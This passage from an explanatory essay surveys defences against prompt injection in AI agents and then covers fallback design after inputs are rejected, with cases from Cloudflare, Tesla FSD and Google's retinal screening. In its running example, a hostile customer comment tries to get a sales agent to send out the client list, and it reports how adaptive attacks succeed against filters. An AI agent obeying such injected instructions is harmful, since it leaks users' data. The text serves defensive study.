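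An attacker can also try repeatedly. If 2% of differently worded injections get through and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the risk grows more slowly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

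A low attack rate may also come from the agent's model rather than the filter. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so even a useless filter would have appeared to stop nearly every attack. Evaluations therefore need to report a filter's result alongside the result for the same agent without the filter.

Shi and colleagues tested their filter, PromptArmor, against an automated attacker that adapted to it, and only 0.3% of attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but the attacker used only one search method, and the filter's developers ran the test.

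### The AutoDojo results

AutoDojo replaces the fixed injections in AgentDojo with ones that a language model revises over six rounds. The simulated attacker receives only each version's success rate and no information about which defence is in use. The main test combines 57 user tasks with the attacker's goals to make 389 cases.

The researchers tested ten defences of three classes. Two change the prompt: a reminder tells the agent not to follow instructions in a tool result, and spotlighting marks where the result begins and ends. Four are filters, including DataFilter, a fine-tuned language model that returns each tool result with suspect instructions removed, much as PromptArmor does. The other four, called system-level defences, restrict the agent's actions. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

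| Defence | Class | Tasks completed without attacks | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
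| Progent | System | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | System | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard weakened the most, blocking every fixed attack but letting more than a quarter of the adaptive ones succeed. It also kept the agent from completing about a third of its ordinary tasks. DataFilter barely affected ordinary work but also lost much of its advantage under adaptive attacks. CaMeL, ROPE and Progent remained effective. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled but stayed low. The increase may be because DRIFT relies partly on a filter, a language model that judges whether text conflicts with the user's task.

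The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo had to report newly written text. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the safer guide. Each result comes from a single run, and one task changes the third column by 1.75 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

GPT-4o-mini is an old and easily misled model. Newer models resist hostile instructions better, but filters perform poorly with them too. DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence. With PIGuard, it completed 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

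Filters did worst on tasks in which the user let the content determine the agent's action. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to read some details from a document, and 54.2% where the document determined the action. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared in two of the three groups of tasks in a second benchmark. A filter has much less evidence that a request to send email is hostile when the manager has told the sales agent to handle whatever customers ask for than when the manager has asked it to summarise comments.

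Researchers reported in October 2025 that adaptive attackers had regained high success rates against most of twelve published defences. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that prompt injection remained an unsolved problem even for strong models.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The system-level defences limit what the agent can do after reading hostile text, so they don't have to recognise it. They do this in three main ways, which designers often combine.

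The simplest defense is to limit the agent's permissions. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a policy that lists which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy. If the manager asks only for an explanation of April's sales, the policy can allow database queries and leave out email. A comment may still lead the agent to try to send the client list, but the code will block the call. Progent can update the policy during the task, so the model that writes the updates is a possible weak point.

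SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. The sales agent breaks this rule when it reads customer comments while able to open the client list and send email. It would satisfy the rule if it only drafted the email and the manager sent it.

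Other defences track where data came from. ROPE records the origin of each sensitive argument in a tool call and blocks the call if the value came from untrusted content. It would allow a call with an email address that the manager typed but block one with an address from a customer comment. The check ignores wording, so it still works if the hostile comment is polite. But it depends on correct labels. If the manager pastes an outsider's message into the request, the software will treat that text as the manager's own.

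CaMeL also separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. For the sales agent, the program might be:

```
sales    = query_sales(region="north", month="2026-04")
comments = get_comments(region="north", month="2026-04")
themes   = reader_model(comments, "List the main complaints")
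send_email(to=regional_heads(), body=summarise(sales, themes))
```

The planning model writes these lines before any model has read the comments. A hostile comment can alter the list of complaints, and therefore the text of the email, but it can't add a step that opens the client list or change who receives the email. Before each call, the software also checks whether every argument comes from an acceptable source.

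A comment can still make the summary false, because writing a summary is an allowed action. CaMeL is not designed to prevent such harms. Information can also leak from it indirectly, for instance through whether a program stops with an error.

### The cost in usefulness

The plan-first design fails when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. "Follow the setup instructions in this file" is a reasonable request, but a planner that isn't allowed to read the file can't carry it out. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences and concluded that 34 can't support tasks of this kind. A common workaround is to ask the user to approve each action that depends on what the agent has read, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

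Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark of tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Progent and another defence, Melon, stopped nearly all attempts to make the agent use a forbidden tool. Both defences helped little when the attack stayed within an allowed action and changed a value, such as the account number the agent copied into a payment, or swayed a decision. Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to below 30%.

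The measured drop in task completion varies widely between tests. CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. In Ma and colleagues' tests without attacks, it reduced DeepSeek-v4-Flash's task completion from 89.5% to 38.6%. Progent lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion by only 3.5 points on AgentDojo, but on the second benchmark, which has more open-ended tasks, it cut completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, completion on that benchmark was 43.3%. ROPE looks like the best compromise in these tests, but some of the same researchers developed both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be more convincing.

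Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and how much they cost. Let V be the value of a completed task, L the loss from a successful attack and a the share of tasks that meet one. A defence that lowers task completion by Δu and attack success by Δs pays for itself if

a × Δs × L > Δu × V

For CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, Δu is 0.404 and Δs is 0.586. If 1 task in 1,000 contains an attack, L must be about 690 times V. For Progent on AgentDojo, the ratio is about 70, but this estimate is rough because Progent's loss is only two of the 57 tasks. Leaking the client list could easily cost a retailer more than 70 sales summaries are worth.

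A short response time can also be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a defence called Progent took 21% less time than the undefended agent because it often stopped tasks early. Another defence, Task Shield, took three times as long as the undefended agent.

### Adaptive tests of permissions

Defences that restrict actions have had far less adaptive testing than filters. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack aimed at the policy writer succeeded 2.6% of the time. These three rates rise to about 39%, 6% and 4% after excluding a group of office tasks on which no attack worked even without a defence.

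The researchers doubt that this shows how Progent would fare against a stronger attacker. They used only one attack template, and the wording meant to deceive the policy writer probably also made the agent less likely to obey the hostile instructions. They work for a security company that builds products on this kind of defence. The protection also reduced task completion under attack from 45.2% to about 26% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

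*INFUSE* (2026) later found worse results when it applied Progent and a control modelled on CaMeL to five agents, with 200 cases for each combination of defence and agent. In nine of the ten combinations, the attack rate was not clearly different from the rate without the defence. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with measurements. *INFUSE* tested its own adaptations of both systems for command-line agents, and it doesn't extend the conclusion to every version of either system. Permissions are hard to set for a command line because one tool can read, delete and send files, so a rule that only allows or forbids the whole tool is too coarse.

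Filters and restrictions are also hard to compare on the same benchmark. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) notes that a planner that never sees the untrusted data makes the injection irrelevant on some tasks but lacks information it needs on others. The choice of tasks can therefore determine which kind of defence looks better.

### Filters as one layer

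The main argument against filters is that attackers can adapt to them. Developers can retrain a filter on the injections that got past it, but Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker can then search again for text that the new version accepts. This is a good reason not to use a filter as the only safeguard on an irreversible action.

Filters are still useful because many attackers don't adapt to them. The injections that Google and Forcepoint found were mostly simple, and a lightweight filter can remove many like them. Filters can also work on tasks that a plan-first design can't handle, and they can remove text that would distort a summary without triggering any forbidden action. They are also easier to add. SC Media reported in 2026 that no mainstream agent framework had adopted CaMeL or similar designs.

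A small classifier can also reduce the cost of running a larger guard by screening text first. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive and 10 are hostile. At the error rates that Shi and colleagues measured, a GPT-4.1 guard that reads every comment would probably catch all 10 and wrongly flag about 56 others. If ProtectAI's classifier goes first and the guard reads only what it flags, the guard reads about 2,850 comments and, if the two make errors independently, wrongly flags about 16. But the classifier lets 2 of the 10 hostile comments through to the agent. The first stage therefore needs to be very sensitive. A classifier that flags half of all clean comments but misses almost no hostile ones still halves the number of calls to the larger model.

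Adding a filter to a permission check may stop fewer attacks than expected from multiplying their failure rates. If the filter misses 30% of attacks and the permission check misses 5%, only 1.5% get through when the two fail independently. But the attacks that stay within the agent's permissions may also look the most like ordinary business text. If the filter misses all of those, 5% still get through.

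The sales agent's permissions should block access to the client list, which it doesn't need to explain a fall in sales, and limit its email to the regional heads' addresses in the company directory. These permissions can't prevent a hostile comment from distorting the summary, but a filter on the comments can make that less likely.

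## What happens after an observation is rejected

The agent still has to act after a gate rejects a height reading or a filter deletes a customer comment, because the drone is still in the air and the manager still wants to know why sales fell. Chow's rule treats the penalty for a rejection as a single number, but that penalty depends on the fallback, especially on how long it takes.

### Six fallbacks compared

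| Fallback | Time needed | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Milliseconds for a sensor, seconds for a query | Gives a bad input another chance to pass, and adds load to a struggling service |
| Last good value | None | The error grows as the value ages |
| Second source | None if it is already running, otherwise seconds or minutes | It may share the fault |
| Reduced operation | Seconds | The task takes longer or stays incomplete |
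| Safe stop | Seconds or minutes | The place or moment may make stopping dangerous |
| Human | Seconds to weeks | The person may be busy, inattentive or too late |

Retrying works well for brief faults. Suppose a gate wrongly rejects 1% of good readings and misses 5% of bad ones, and its errors on successive attempts are independent. One retry cuts the false-reject rate to 0.01%. But if the sensor is broken, one retry also raises the chance of accepting a bad reading from 5% to 9.75%, and four retries raise it to 23%. Software should therefore limit the number of attempts.

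Reusing the last good value takes no time, but the value is soon out of date. If a drone descends at 3 m/s and its controller can tolerate a height error of 1 m, a held height reading is usable for a third of a second. Extrapolating from the last known speed works for longer. If the drone's speed can't change by more than 2 m/s each second, the error after t seconds is at most ½ × 2 × t², which stays within 1 m for a full second. Engineers also have to test what happens when the hold ends, because that is when the algorithm on Qantas flight 72 failed.

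An agent can stop safely only if it has a safe state to stop in. A car can brake to a halt, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air falls, and one that hovers will eventually run out of battery. Landing requires a height reading, which may be the input that the gate has just rejected, so the fallback has to work without it.

Stopping the sales agent does much less harm, because the manager can usually wait. The software can also let the agent continue without the rejected result. It should then withhold the result completely, since agents did worse with misleading evidence than with none. If the rejected result was last month's revenue, the agent should report that the figure is missing.

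Engineers can combine fallbacks so that a fast one gives a slow one time to work. Suppose the drone is 30 m up and descending at 3 m/s when the gate rejects its lidar readings. It would reach the ground in 10 seconds, but an operator might need 20 seconds to look at the video and decide what to do. If the drone first stops descending and uses its barometer to hold its height, the operator has until the battery runs out to decide.

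### How false rejects add up

A false-reject rate of 1% sounds harmless, but an input often has to pass several checks. If there are ten, each with a 1% rate, and their errors are independent, the share of good inputs that they reject is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The same thing happens over the course of a task. If a single 1% check runs at each of 50 steps, the share of fault-free tasks that it interrupts at least once is

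1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If all ten checks ran at every step, only about 1 task in 150 would finish without an interruption. To interrupt at most 5% of 50-step tasks, a single check could reject only about 0.1% of good inputs. If there were ten checks, each could reject only about 0.01%.

Real checks are rarely independent. A blurred camera frame may fail the sharpness, novelty and confidence checks together. If all ten checks reject the same 1% of good inputs, the combined false-reject rate stays at 1%. If each check still rejects 1% of good inputs, but only half of those rejections are shared by all ten checks and the rest are independent, the combined rate is about 5.4%.

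False rejects can also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose the sales agent's gate rejects any result that contains an accented store name, and 1% of tasks concern a region where every result contains one. The gate still rejects 1% of good inputs, but it now interrupts 1% of tasks instead of 39%. It rejects every result in those tasks, so retrying doesn't help.

A human operator who can handle the average number of rejected observations may be unavailable when many are rejected at once. Suppose one operator covers 100 drones, each drone makes three flights an hour, and 1% of flights need five minutes of help. The operator gets an average of three calls an hour and is busy a quarter of the time. If fog then covers the city and all 100 drones call at once, the last one waits more than eight hours.

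### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a worldwide outage on November 18, 2025 because its software had no adequate fallback for a bad file (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score, which helps its customers block automated visitors. The machine-learning model that computes the score reads a file listing its input features. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes so the model can keep up with new bots, and Cloudflare distributes the file across its whole network.

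At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions. The query listed a table's columns without specifying which database. That had caused no trouble while the query had access to only one, but after the change it also returned columns from a second database, and the file filled with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features. The software reserved memory for them in advance and so had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded.

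Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the program that handles requests. The newer version detected that the file was too big, but its code didn't handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on that version who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores saw no effect.

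The older version failed silently and did less damage overall, but the damage depended on how customers used the score. On Cloudflare's scale, real scores run from 1 to 99 and zero means the model computed no score, so a customer's rule could treat zero separately. But a rule that blocks every score below 30, for example, also blocks visitors the model hasn't assessed. If low scores had meant "human" instead of "bot", a similar threshold rule would have admitted every bot, and customers might not have noticed for days.

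The newer version produced errors that were easy to notice. They reached customers by 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. Finding the cause took much longer. The permissions change was reaching the database cluster gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also went down at the time. This was a coincidence, but it made an attack seem more likely.

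At 14:24, the engineers stopped the distribution of new files. They then restored an earlier file and restarted the proxy, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The software could have used the same fallback automatically, by keeping the previous file whenever a new one failed the check. The bot scores would have been slightly out of date, but the websites would probably have stayed up. The software would also have to raise an alarm, because otherwise it might keep using the same old file for weeks.

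The engineers also used reduced operation. At 13:05, they moved two internal services to the older proxy, which had the same fault but did less harm. After the good file was in place, retries and a backlog of login attempts slowed the recovery by overloading the customer dashboard until about 15:30. Software can limit this effect by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so that clients don't all retry at once.

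Cloudflare said it would start checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users. It also planned to add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere and to review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

### Warnings that come too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has a quality gate with a human fallback. FSD steers and brakes the car, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Because FSD uses only cameras to detect the road, Tesla added software, called a degradation detection system, that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust interferes with the cameras.

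The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this software in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

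Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last stage before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

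The crashes are good evidence that the warnings can fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody has published how often the system warned drivers in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for the intervals between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising the problem, the warning to the driver and FSD handing over control. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver may miss a silent alert, so the time until the driver reacts can be longer than the time until the alert appears.

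Tesla's reply was due on August 12. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, and its timeline showed no resulting recall.

A rough calculation shows how early a warning has to come. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who needs 2 seconds to look up and start braking covers 60 m in that time. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another

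30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 m

The driver therefore needs the warning at least 124 m before the stopped vehicle, or about 4 seconds before the car would hit it. A warning 1 second before impact is correct, but the car hits the vehicle before the driver starts to brake.

In thick fog, even a perfect detector may spot the stopped vehicle too late. If the cameras see only 60 m ahead, the same driver can stop in time only from speeds below about 65 km/h. The system therefore has to react to the fog itself and slow the car before anything appears in front of it.

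Engineers testing an input quality gate should count an alarm as a catch only if it leaves enough time for the fallback. Suppose a driver needs 4 seconds to take over. If a detector detects 95% of dangerous conditions but gives the driver 4 seconds in only half of those cases, it catches about 48% of dangerous conditions in time.

Making the detector more sensitive would usually give earlier warnings but also more false alarms, and a car that slows down for no reason can be dangerous too. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation into such complaints on the same day it sent the information request, citing the low hazard to drivers and a drop in reports. The agency had 300 reports of unexpected slowing when it opened the case in 2022, compared with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half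 of 2026.

Tesla had issued software updates in early 2022 to reduce the unexpected slowing. The two cases don't show that these updates made the visibility warnings worse. But NHTSA asks in its letter which later updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they also made the system miss more real hazards.

### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google tested a system in Thailand that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes at the time and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been taking the photographs and sending them to specialists elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results for normal-looking images typically came back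 within one to two weeks. Google's system could in principle give an answer in under 10 minutes.

Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Google's medical AI system had a gate that rejected poor-quality photographs because blurs and dark areas can hide signs of disease. Many clinics had poor lighting, and the gate rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The system's laboratory accuracy of over 90% was therefore a poor guide to how many patients would get a useful answer.

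If a patient's image failed the check, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For some people that meant losing a day's work or finding a way to travel without a car. It could also cause needless anxiety, because a rejected image doesn't indicate whether the patient has the disease.

The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Editing an image to pass a quality gate is risky because brightening a dark area can't restore details the camera didn't record. Retakes were also slow. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

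The rejection rate for patients can be higher than the rate for images. Suppose the gate rejects 20% of images and a patient needs a readable photograph of each eye. If rejections are independent, 36% of patients will have at least one rejected image. If every rejection has a cause that affects both photographs, such as a badly lit room, the figure is 20%.

According to Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), the researchers then stopped automatically referring every patient whose images were rejected and had eye specialists review the images alongside the patients' medical records. This avoided some unnecessary trips without a better model. But it took more of the specialists' already scarce time, so it would be harder to maintain in a national programme with the same rejection rate.

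Rejection rates have remained high in later work. A review in Retinal Physician describes a Thai study in which a deep-learning system performed as well as specialists, but quality checks rejected 8% to 39% of images.

Patients whose images are rejected may have disease, and their next images may also be unreadable. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were unusable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% still had unusable images. About 1 in 7 of those with a readable result had retinopathy, though some may have developed it between screenings.

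People with unusable images were also older than the others, with an average age of 72. A system that leaves out rejected images would therefore serve older patients worse, and its accuracy figures wouldn't show this. When the Scottish programme can't get a satisfactory photograph, it uses a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope.
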